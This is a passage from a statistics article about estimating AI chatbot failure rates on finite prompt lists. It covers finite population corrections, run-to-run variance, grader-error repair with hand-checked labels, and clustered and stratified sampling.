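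Push intervals are a poor choice for reporting rare failures. Their fixed width must be large enough for the hardest case, a failure rate near 50%, where the corrected normal interval for 900 of 1,000 prompts spans about 21 prompts. The exact interval for 9 failures spans only 4. The optimality result also depends on adding a random number between −½ and ½ to the observed count, so two teams with identical results could report different intervals. Bartroff and Chakraborty tested the hypergeometric version only on samples of 10 and 20 from a population of 500, a much lower coverage than in the running example.

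### Scores between 0 and 1

Some graders give partial scores, such as 0.5 for an answer that reveals only some of the harmful details. The hypergeometric distribution doesn't apply to these scores because it requires each prompt to either pass or fail. If many prompts have scores above zero, the corrected normal interval still works well. Otherwise the team can use a bound that holds for any scores within a known range.

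The classic bound is Serfling's inequality from 1974, which gave a margin of ±1.44 points for the running example in the previous section. In the form that Lin and colleagues quote, if every score lies between a and b, the probability that the sample average exceeds the list's average by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt² / ((1 − (n − 1)/N)(b − a)²))

The same limit applies to the probability of falling short by t. Hoeffding's older inequality, which has no term for the size of the list, gives ±4.53 points in the running example.

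Serfling's factor doesn't quite reach zero, so the margin is still ±0.14 points after a census of all 1,000 prompts, even though the team then knows the average exactly. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, reworked the proof to fix this. When the sample is more than half the list, they replace 1 − (n − 1)/N with (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which is zero for a census. At 900 prompts, the change narrows the margin by only about 0.01 points.

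Bardenet and Maillard's second bound is more useful for rare failures because it accounts for how much the scores vary. If the scores vary as little as pass-or-fail results with a 1% failure rate, and the team knows the scores' standard deviation, the second bound gives about ±0.87 points instead of ±1.43. At a 10% failure rate, the advantage disappears. In practice the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the sample, and Bardenet and Maillard provide a version with extra terms for that case.

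Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, prove a lower limit on the width of a valid interval when scores have a fixed set of possible values and the confidence level is very high. They also construct an interval whose width is within constant factors of that limit. They acknowledge that it is too wide to be practical for ordinary samples, so they propose a second interval for any scores between 0 and 1. In tests on samples of 500 from populations of 1,000, the second interval's width was about midway between those of the corrected normal interval and Bardenet and Maillard's interval.

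However, the narrower interval has a weaker guarantee. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that if someone applies it to larger and larger populations, with ever stricter confidence levels, it will miss the true average only a finite number of times. This result doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular list of 1,000 prompts, so a team testing a single list can't rely on the interval as it can on Serfling's bound.

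Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, combine narrow intervals with a guarantee that holds for every list of scores. Their method treats each possible average as a claim that a gambler tries to disprove. Suppose the claim is that the 1,000 scores average 1%, so they add up to 10. If the first 800 scores add up to 9, the remaining 200 must add up to 1, an average of 0.5%. The gambler bets that the next score will be higher than that. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of turning $1 into $40. A second gambler bets on lower scores. The 95% interval contains every average for which neither gambler reaches $40.

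Earlier betting methods had the same guarantee. The new one sets the size of each bet to maximise the chance of reaching the target by the end of the sample, allowing for the way uncertainty shrinks as the list runs out. If the share of prompts tested stays the same, the interval's width approaches that of the corrected normal interval as the list grows. The team has to fix the sample size beforehand.

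In tests on nine kinds of population, with lists of 50 to a million items and half of each list sampled, the method's 99% intervals were generally narrower than the best earlier betting intervals. Results were similar for lists of 4,000 items with 10% to 90% sampled. When the scores varied very little, the method's conservative initial estimate of their variance made the intervals wider for the shortest lists and the smallest samples, so short lists with rare failures benefit least.

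For scores of 0 and 1, the new intervals were about as wide as exact hypergeometric ones. A team with pass-or-fail results therefore has little reason to use the new intervals, especially since the betting interval can change with the order of the prompts, while the hypergeometric interval depends only on the counts.

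## Models that answer differently each time, and graders that err

The corrected interval for the running example, 9.4% to 10.6%, depends on the assumption that each prompt always passes or always fails. Most chatbots generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails on one run may pass on the next. Each prompt then has a probability of failing, and the listed-prompt failure rate is the average of those 1,000 probabilities. Even running every prompt once gives only an estimate of that average.

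### Two sources of error

Let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i fails on a single run. These probabilities differ between prompts, with variance S² over the list. The results for prompt i also differ between runs, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and σ² is the average of this run-to-run variance over the list. The team draws n prompts at random, runs each one r times and averages all the results.

If the team knew the exact failure probability of every prompt it drew, the only error would come from the choice of prompts. The probabilities are fixed numbers on a finite list, so the correction applies to them as it did to fixed passes and failures, and the variance is (1 − f)S²/n.

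In practice the team has only r runs of each prompt. Their average misses pᵢ by a random amount with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/r. These misses are independent between prompts, so averaging over n prompts adds σ²/(n·r). They also average out to zero whichever prompts the team draws, so the two variances simply add up:

variance = (1 − f)S²/n + σ²/(n·r)

Only the first term has the correction, because the list of prompts is finite but each prompt can be run any number of times. Testing every prompt removes the first term and leaves σ²/(N·r).

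Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score in the same way, but omits the factor 1 − f because he assumes an infinite super-population. In one of his examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. The table applies these figures to a test of 900 of 1,000 prompts.

| Calculation | Runs per prompt | 95% half-width |
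|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | ±3.3 points |
| Correction applied to the whole variance | 1 | ±1.0 points |
| Correction applied only to differences between prompts | 1 | ±2.7 points |
| Correction applied only to differences between prompts | 10 | ±1.0 points |

The second row is wrong, and its "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 54% of the time. (It matches the last row because 1/r and 1 − f both happen to be 0.1.) Testing the remaining 100 prompts once would reduce the half-width only from ±2.7 to ±2.5.

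The interval in the second row is valid for a narrower quantity, the number of failures this round of testing would have found if the team had finished the list. The hypergeometric interval estimates the same quantity when failures are rare. But a second round would give a different total, and users will get newly generated answers, as in a second round.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence when the model's answers vary. If 900 of the 1,000 prompts each pass once, the team can no longer conclude that at most one prompt on the list can fail, because every prompt might fail occasionally. The 95% upper limit on the average failure probability is the binomial limit, 0.33%.

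### Estimating the two parts

The team doesn't know S² or σ², so it needs a formula that uses only its results. It first averages the r runs of each prompt and calculates s², the sample variance of those averages. Each average contains some leftover randomness from the runs, so s² is on average S² + σ²/r, which is larger than S². Multiplying by (1 − f)/n gives, on average,

(1 − f)S²/n + (1 − f)σ²/(n·r)

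The first term is right, but the second is too small by f·σ²/(n·r). Since f is n/N, the missing amount is σ²/(N·r), and adding an estimate of it gives the usable formula:

estimated variance = (1 − f)s²/n + σ̂²/(N·r)

To calculate σ̂², the team computes p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × r/(r − 1) for each prompt, where p̂ᵢ is the share of that prompt's runs that failed, and averages the results. The factor r/(r − 1) corrects for measuring the runs against their own average, which makes them look slightly too consistent. The factor is undefined at r = 1, so the formula can't be used with one run per prompt. This is appropriate, because a single failure could come from a prompt that always fails or from one that fails half the time.

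The team need not run every prompt in the sample twice. Suppose it reruns 200 of its 900 prompts, chosen at random, and 12 of them change between pass and fail. With two runs, the sample variance is 0.5 for a prompt that changes and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average, σ̂², is 0.5 × 12/200, or 0.03. If the team bases its estimate on the first runs alone, the variance of the estimate is 0.1 × 0.09/900 + 0.03/1,000, or 0.00004. The half-width is ±1.2 points, twice the ±0.6 for a chatbot whose answers never change.

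If the team has no second runs, it should report the uncorrected interval of ±2.0 points. The run-to-run variance can't exceed the total variance, s², and setting σ̂² equal to s² turns the formula back into s²/n.

Some evaluators instead repeat the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that, for 100 questions with five runs each, an estimate based on the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread within each question. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the first ignores most of the data.

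Two tasks with the same overall failure rate can differ in how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST compared two tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. One was solving word problems about tables of data, and the other was judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator testing most of a fixed list would therefore gain more from the correction on the table questions.

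### What repeated runs have found

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 LeetCode programming problems, with a low but non-zero level of randomness. LeetCode's automatic judge decided whether each program worked. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems.

An evaluator might pool one model's 495 runs, five on each of 99 problems, and use the ordinary formula for independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that this interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. For a model that passes half the time, the pooled half-width is ±4.4 points, when the right figures would be roughly ±9.0 for new problems and ±2.2 for the fixed set. The interval is too narrow for new problems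 because five runs of one problem provide less information about new problems than single runs of five different problems would. It is too wide for the fixed set because the formula treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance.

Differences between problems typically accounted for about 74% of the variance of a single run. If ρ is that share, the right factor for a test with one run per prompt is 1 − fρ instead of 1 − f. With ρ = 0.74, the running example's half-width would be ±1.1 points. This is a rough guide, because coding problems may be more clear-cut than harmful requests, and the share depends on how randomly the model chooses its words.

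Repeating runs helps more when most of the list has been tested than most published advice suggests, because that advice usually concerns wider populations. In Miller's example, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance of a wider-population estimate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for such an estimate by only 14% for the typical model. When every prompt has been tested, each doubling of the runs halves the variance. If 900 of 1,000 prompts have been tested in Miller's example, repetition can remove up to 95% of the variance.

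The team should still run every prompt once before repeating many of them, except for the small set of second runs needed to estimate σ². For a fixed total number of runs, the second term in the variance stays the same, while the first falls as the runs cover more prompts. In the same example, 900 runs give ±2.7 points if the team runs 900 prompts once and ±3.3 if it runs 450 prompts twice. With 9,000 runs, the margin is ±0.8 if the team runs every prompt nine times and ±1.0 if it runs 900 prompts ten times.

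Comparisons between two versions of a model are especially sensitive to run-to-run variance, because taking the difference between their scores on each prompt removes much of the variation between prompts but leaves the randomness of the answers. Wang found this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error of the difference due to run-to-run randomness was typically more than twice that due to the choice of questions, so run-to-run variance typically made up at least four-fifths of the total.

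In the earlier test of the patched chatbot, the corrected interval ran from a 1.6-point fall in failures to a 0.7-point fall. If four-fifths of the variance comes from differences between runs, the interval widens to run from a 2.4-point fall to a 0.2-point rise, and the team would need more runs of both versions before it could say that the patch had helped.

### Temperature zero

Evaluators often try to avoid this by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and setting it to zero should give greedy decoding, which has no randomness.

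Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the model will be used that way. He imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a right answer ranges evenly from one-third to 1 across questions, for an average score of 67%. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where that chance is above one-half and always fails the rest, so the score rises to 75%. He also warns that variance between questions can increase. That matters less on a nearly complete list, where the correction removes most of this variance, but the average still changes.

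Answers may still vary at temperature zero. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting on a large open model and got 80 different answers. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch can slightly change the calculations. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software slows the server by roughly a third. Companies that sell access to models over the internet don't currently guarantee identical answers, and Anthropic warns users in its documentation to expect differences.

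A model can word its reply differently without changing the result, so safety evaluators need to know how often a refusal becomes an answer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each at every temperature tested. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of the requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

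Some of those changes came from the grader. One model, Qwen 2.5, gave exactly the same text all five times for 154 requests, but the grader labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. So at least nine of that model's 81 changes at temperature zero were not changes in its behaviour. The real number is probably higher, because Larsen could only detect grader noise where all five replies matched exactly.

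Small differences can grow when a model works through many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models as coding agents, each with two sets of tools, and ran every combination ten times on the same 500 software tasks. At temperature zero, one combination solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Every run included all 500 tasks, so the choice of tasks did not contribute to the difference. The spread of scores was no smaller at temperature zero than at the recommended setting in any of the six combinations.

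Bjarnason and colleagues also report a real example of Miller's warning about the average. With one set of tools, a model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. A team should therefore test at the temperature its users will get, and measure the run-to-run variance at that temperature.

### Failing at least once in r runs

An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon can send the same request ten times and needs only one reply that complies. For harms like this, the team may want to count a prompt as failing if at least one of r runs fails. The share of prompts that fail by this definition can be far larger than the average failure rate.

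The probability that prompt i fails at least once in r independent runs is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ʳ, where pᵢ is its probability of failing on a single run. Suppose a chatbot's average failure rate across 1,000 prompts is 10%. If 100 prompts always fail and the other 900 never do, 10% of prompts fail at least once in ten runs. If every prompt fails a tenth of the time, about 65% do. Running each prompt only once can't distinguish these two cases.

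In the coding study, Bjarnason and colleagues report how often agents succeeded at least once or every time. Converted to failure rates, their results show that one agent failed 65.6% of single attempts, failed at least once in five attempts on 84.5% of the tasks, and failed all five times on 47.1%. Such figures are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and comparing figures based on different numbers of attempts is misleading.

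Extra runs make the estimate more precise. If a prompt fails c times in m runs, the chance that a random selection of r of those runs includes a failure is

1 − C(m − c, r)/C(m, r)

For example, two failures in ten runs give an estimate of 78% for "at least once in five". The team averages this figure over the prompts. If m equals r, each prompt counts as failing if any run failed. That result still depends partly on chance, so a census with r runs per prompt has run-to-run error for the new target, just as a census with one run per prompt does for the average rate. To measure that error directly, the team needs two separate sets of r runs, or at least 2r runs in total, on some of the prompts.

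The team should not claim to know how many prompts can *ever* fail, because a prompt that passes all ten runs could still have a failure probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Larsen estimates that an attacker would typically need about two tries to get a model to comply, but counts only the 454 pairs of request and model in which the model complied at least once in 20 runs. The estimate therefore leaves out pairs with rarer failures and describes the pairs most prone to failure.

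The same caution applies to claims that a particular prompt reliably fails. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, used a fixed set of 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", with four runs per model. Some models repeated an unusual answer, but four runs could not rule out chance, so Parikh ran the 144 suspicious cases 20 times each. In most of them the model did favor the unusual answer, typically giving it with 90% probability. For the chatbot, four failures out of four show only that a prompt fails at least 47% of the time, while 20 out of 20 raise that lower limit to 86%. Estimating the average failure rate does not require this many runs per prompt, because the errors on separate prompts largely cancel.

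Taking a majority vote over several runs also changes the quantity being estimated. In a simulation by Indeed, the model was right 70% of the time on single runs. Intervals based on the most common answer in three runs contained that 70% only 6.7% of the time, because the vote was more accurate than a single answer. For a chatbot that fails 10% of the time on every prompt, a majority vote of three would give a failure rate of 2.8%, which is the right figure only if the deployed system also takes a vote.

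### When the grader makes mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the scoring is correct. In many tests, another language model decides which answers are failures, and it is sometimes wrong. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a model on fixed prompts, in one experiment using 32 prompts with 64 draws each, and keeps the grader's first score for every distinct answer. The paper says explicitly that its standard errors cover the randomness of the answers but not of the grading.

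Random grading mistakes that differ on each reading behave like run-to-run variance, so more runs reduce them. Consistent mistakes remain however many prompts and runs the team adds. When Larsen had two models grade the same 35,005 replies, one labelled 5.6% as full compliance and the other 8.3%, a gap that the choice of prompts can't explain.

Suppose the chatbot's grader misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader reports on average

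0.90θ + 0.02(1 − θ) = 0.02 + 0.88θ

| True failure rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

The reported failure rate is too high when failures are rare, because there are many passing answers that the grader can flag by mistake, and too low when failures are common. At a true failure rate of 1%, more than two-thirds of the flagged answers should have passed.

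In the running example, the grader flagged 90 of 900 answers, or 10%. Solving the equation gives a true rate of 0.08/0.88, or 9.1%, which is outside the corrected interval of 9.4% to 10.6%. The uncorrected interval would have included 9.1%, but only because it overstated the sampling error. As coverage rises, sampling error shrinks, and a grading error of less than one percentage point can become the largest error in the result.

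### Repairing the rate with hand-checked answers

The team can estimate the grader's error rates by having people check some of the answers. Two terms from medical testing are useful here. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of real passes that it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard repair, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which solves the equation above for any grader:

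true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people check a random 330 of the 900 answers and find 30 failures and 300 passes. The grader caught 27 of the 30 failures and flagged 6 of the 300 passes, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 98%. The repaired rate is again 9.1%.

But those percentages come from small samples, and their error must go into the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula, to which they add small-sample adjustments:

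variance = [V + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

V is the variance of the reported rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hand-checked failures and passes. If the chatbot's answers don't vary between runs, V is the corrected 0.00001. The uncertain specificity adds 0.000054 and the uncertain sensitivity adds 0.000025. Together they widen the interval from ±0.6 to about ±2.1 points. Testing all 1,000 prompts would only narrow it to ±2.0, because V is a small part of the total.

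This formula treats the hand-checked answers as a separate sample. When they are a random part of the graded answers, as here, the team can subtract the grader's net error instead. Among the 330 answers, the grader made six false alarms and three misses, so its count was three too high, which is 0.9 percentage points. The adjusted rate is 10.0 − 0.9 = 9.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests a refined version called PPI++, which adjusts the weight given to the grader's results to reduce the variance.

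The simple subtraction has its own finite population correction. People have checked 330 of the 900 answers, so the grader's net error is uncertain only for the other 570. With this correction, the half-width is about 1.5 points. Using only the 330 human labels would give 2.5 points. If people checked all 900 answers, the grader would add no uncertainty and the half-width would return to 0.6 points.

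### When the repair fails

Rare failures are difficult to measure even with a good grader. If the true failure rate is 1%, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of correct answers will raise more false alarms than it catches failures, and a small error in its estimated specificity can be larger than the whole failure rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether recommended products and films exist in a given catalogue, had this problem with films. It estimated specificity from only three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four rates fell below zero after correction for grader error.

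A very large test can't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small hand-checked set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. People labelled 164 pairs, and the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers correctly accounted for the uncertainty in these two rates by varying both at random in 10,000 resamples. If few of the pairs are truly similar, the small number of hand-labelled dissimilar pairs alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±4 percentage points in the corrected share of similar pairs, however many pairs the model classifies.

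Fiedler judges a grader by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The chatbot's grader scores 0.88. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this number, so a grader at 0.3 would roughly triple the effect of any error in the reported rate or in the hand-checked figures. PPI++ performed better with poor graders in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs hand-checked answers from each model under test.

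Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it still works when the share of failures differs between the hand-checked answers and the test. But it requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and Fiedler found that they can change sharply between models. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using one set of hand-checked answers for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

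The team could misjudge the patched chatbot in the same way. Suppose the patch leaves the true failure rate at 9.1% but makes failures harder to spot, so the grader now misses 30% of them instead of 10%. It would flag 8.2% of the answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 7.0%, so the failure rate would seem to have fallen by about two points when it hadn't changed. The team should hand-check answers from both versions, and the checkers should not see the grader's verdict first. The labelling form in the catalogue study showed the verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls human labels towards the grader's.

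## Prompts drawn in groups, in strata or with unequal chances

The interval of 9.4% to 10.6% assumes that the team drew its 900 prompts one at a time, with the same chance for each. Teams often draw in other ways, such as picking whole request types because each type needs its own specialist to grade the answers, or testing the most dangerous requests more heavily. The finite population correction still works for such samples, but the team has to apply it to whatever it drew at random.

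### Drawing whole request types

Suppose again that each prompt always passes or always fails and that the grader makes no mistakes. The team draws 18 of its 20 request types at random and runs all 50 prompts in each. It has run 900 of the 1,000 prompts, as before, but it made only 18 random choices. The sample therefore has 18 units, and the score of each unit is the failure rate for that type. If the list has G types, the team draws g of them, and s is the standard deviation between the types' failure rates, then

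standard error = √((1 − g/G) × s²/g)

With a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is √(0.1 × 10²/18), or about 0.75 points, against 0.32 for 900 prompts drawn singly. The multiplier also rises, because 18 scores give only a rough estimate of s. Student's t distribution with 17 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of units, gives a 95% multiplier of 2.11 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore about ±1.6 points instead of ±0.6.

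Treating the 900 prompts as separate draws would be a serious mistake. In the earlier example, the chatbot fails on 20% of the prompts for ten of the types and on none for the other ten. The failure rate the team sees depends only on which two types are left out, and it will be 8.9%, 10% or 11.1%, with probabilities of about 24%, 53% and 24%. An interval of ±0.6 points contains the true rate of 10% only when the team sees 10%, so its coverage is 53%. An interval of ±1.6 points always contains the true rate.

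Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests whose prompts come from a small number of templates:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts give about as much precision as 29 independent ones. In the chatbot example, m is 50 and ρ is about 0.093, so the design effect is 5.6. Testing 900 prompts in 18 whole types estimates the rate on this list about as precisely as testing 618 prompts drawn individually.

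### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. The calculation starts with each question's score minus the overall average. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two differences together. The sum of these products, counting each pair in both orders, goes into the variance:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of products)/n²

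If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
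|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Of the three, MGSM is the closest to the chatbot list, which has each phrasing in five languages. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. If the chatbot's results are equally correlated, and the team draws 180 of its 200 phrasings and runs each in all five languages, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.28, or about 2.1, and the standard error is about 0.46 points. Drawing small groups loses much less precision than drawing whole request types.

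Paraphrases form groups too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, so the 195 prompts in one of its tests become 75 units. This grouping changes the error bar but not the estimate, though it can still affect conclusions. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that allowing for correlations between prompts can change how models rank on major benchmarks.

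Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. For 18 equal request types, Miller's formula with the usual 1.96 gives an interval about a tenth narrower than the t-based interval, which the team should use instead.

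### Groups that the sample leaves out

Miller's formula treats the groups as draws from an unlimited supply, so it has no correction for the size of the list. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that correlation within groups is not in itself a reason to use clustered errors. In their view, the way the sample was drawn justifies clustering only if the population of interest includes groups missing from the sample.

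Abadie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment has an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They repeatedly drew 1% of the people at random, about 1,000 from every cluster, and estimated the average effect. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals contained the true value every time.

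Each error is correct for a different question. If the population had contained 1,000 clusters and the researchers had drawn 100 of them, the clustered error would have been the right one. The data from 100 clusters look the same either way, so the researcher has to know how the sample was drawn and which clusters the claim covers. Abadie and colleagues derive an exact variance that includes the finite population correction, with clusters as the units. The part of the variance due to missing clusters is multiplied by 1 − P, where P is the share of clusters drawn.

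For the chatbot, suppose the team runs 45 of the 50 prompts in each of the 20 types. Because every type is included, differences between types add nothing to the error in the listed-prompt rate. The correct standard error is about 0.30 points. A clustered standard error would be about 2.2 points, roughly seven times too large. It would also be too large for 900 prompts drawn individually, because they would almost certainly include every type.

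Miller's analysis is therefore compatible with that of Abadie and colleagues. Miller's target includes passages that DROP doesn't contain, so 1.34 points is a reasonable error for it. A full run leaves no such error in a claim about DROP's own questions.

### The precedent of US school tests

Analysts of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US school tests mentioned earlier, had to decide how to treat samples that included most of a state's schools. The tests draw schools first and then students within them. Chromy considered correcting only the part of the variance that comes from differences between schools:

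variance = (1 − g/G) × (variance between schools)/g + (variance within schools)/(number of students tested)

If every school takes part, the between-school term disappears and only the choice of students matters. Chromy applied the formula to an imaginary state with 80 large schools, where the existing rules called for testing 2,500 students across all 80. Testing 25 students in each of 54 to 58 schools would match the precision that the standard design achieves in a state with an unlimited number of schools. This would require over 40% fewer students.

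Chromy's calculations show that when a sample includes every school, similarity between students at the same school makes the sample more informative, although it normally does the reverse. In the 80-school state, the 2,500 students give the same precision as 2,778 independently sampled students if the correlation within schools is 0.10, and 3,125 if it is 0.20. Including every school removes the variance between schools, which is a larger share of the total when the schools differ more.

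NAEP's variance calculation has allowed for a finite population correction for schools since 2011, according to *Computation of Replicate Weights for the 2017 Assessment*, a technical page from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). Schools that are certain to be in the sample have no sampling variability, so their correction factor can be viewed as zero, according to NCES's *Computing School-Level Replicate Factors for the 2017 Assessment*. NAEP's weighting procedures for 2026 include the correction for the tests of particular school grades but not for the long-term trend assessment.

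An AI team can make the same choice at each level of its list. The table shows the chatbot's standard error if the team runs 45 of the 50 prompts of each type and the failure rates by type are the same as before.

| What the claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | 0.30 points |
| These 20 types, including similar prompts not on the list | 0.94 points |
| Other types of request as well | about 2.2 points |

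The second row follows Chromy's approach and would suit the earlier example of a company that bans exactly these 20 types.

### Adding up strata

When the team makes a separate random draw from each group, the groups are called strata. Each stratum has its own size Nₕ, sample nₕ, sampling fraction fₕ and sample variance sₕ². The team applies the correction within each stratum, weights the results by the strata's shares of the list, and adds them:

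variance = sum over strata of (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − fₕ) × sₕ²/nₕ

A stratum tested in full has fₕ = 1, so it contributes no sampling error.

Suppose four types of request about weapons make up 200 of the 1,000 prompts. The team runs all 200 and draws 700 of the other 800. It finds 48 failures among the weapons prompts and 42 among the other 700. That second failure rate is 6%, which suggests 48 failures among all 800. Adding the 48 weapons failures gives an estimate of 96 in 1,000, or 9.6%. The raw sample rate of 90 in 900, or 10%, is probably too high because the weapons prompts fail more often and are overrepresented in the sample.

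Only the 800 prompts contribute to the standard error. Their sampling fraction is 0.875, and the standard error for the whole list is 0.8 × √(0.125 × 0.06 × 0.94/699), or 0.25 points. The interval runs from 9.1% to 10.1%. Using the overall sampling fraction of 0.9 would be wrong because neither stratum was sampled at that rate.

Stratifying helps most when failure rates differ greatly between strata. Drawing 45 prompts from each of the 20 types reduces the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.30 points, because most of the variation is between prompts of the same type. Stratifying also guarantees enough prompts to estimate a failure rate for each type, though these estimates are much less precise than the overall one.

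Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured the error of stratified estimates on 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, which they treated as a finite population. They already had the answers of Microsoft's phi-4 model to every question, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. They repeatedly drew 10% of the questions, with the 34 task types as strata, and applied the finite population correction within each stratum. A task type had about 27 sampled questions on average, and its estimated accuracy was typically off by about 8 points, whereas the standard error of the overall accuracy would have been at most 1.6 points. They reduced the typical error for a task type to about 6 points with a model that combines information from related types and from other models' past results.

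### AMLworld-Compact

Some strata are worth testing in full, while others need only a small sample. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *AMLworld-Compact* to test whether language models can detect money laundering. They drew on AMLworld, a collection of artificial bank transactions labelled illicit or benign. One of its test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which only 1,251 are illicit. Each transaction needs its own prompt, so a full test takes over a million prompts.

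Nitarach and colleagues kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and twice as many benign ones, for a total of 3,753. They kept all 363 benign transactions that conventional detection programs had rated fairly suspicious, then divided the other benign transactions into three strata of 335,000 to 345,000 and drew 713 from each. A false alarm on one of those 713 therefore counts as roughly 470 or 480 false alarms in the full set.

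The sample includes every illicit transaction, so recall, the share of illicit transactions that a model flags, has no sampling error, even though the sample is less than 0.4% of the full test set. This applies only to a fixed set of predictions, since a model may flag different transactions when it runs again.

Precision, the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, also depends on false alarms among the benign transactions, most of which nobody tested. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, depends on them too. Nitarach and colleagues tested their sampling method on conventional detection programs after learning those programs' results on the full set. They used one family of programs to define the strata and evaluated another, with 500 draws for each combination. The average width of the 95% intervals for F1 ranged from 27 to 55 points, depending on the data and the programs.

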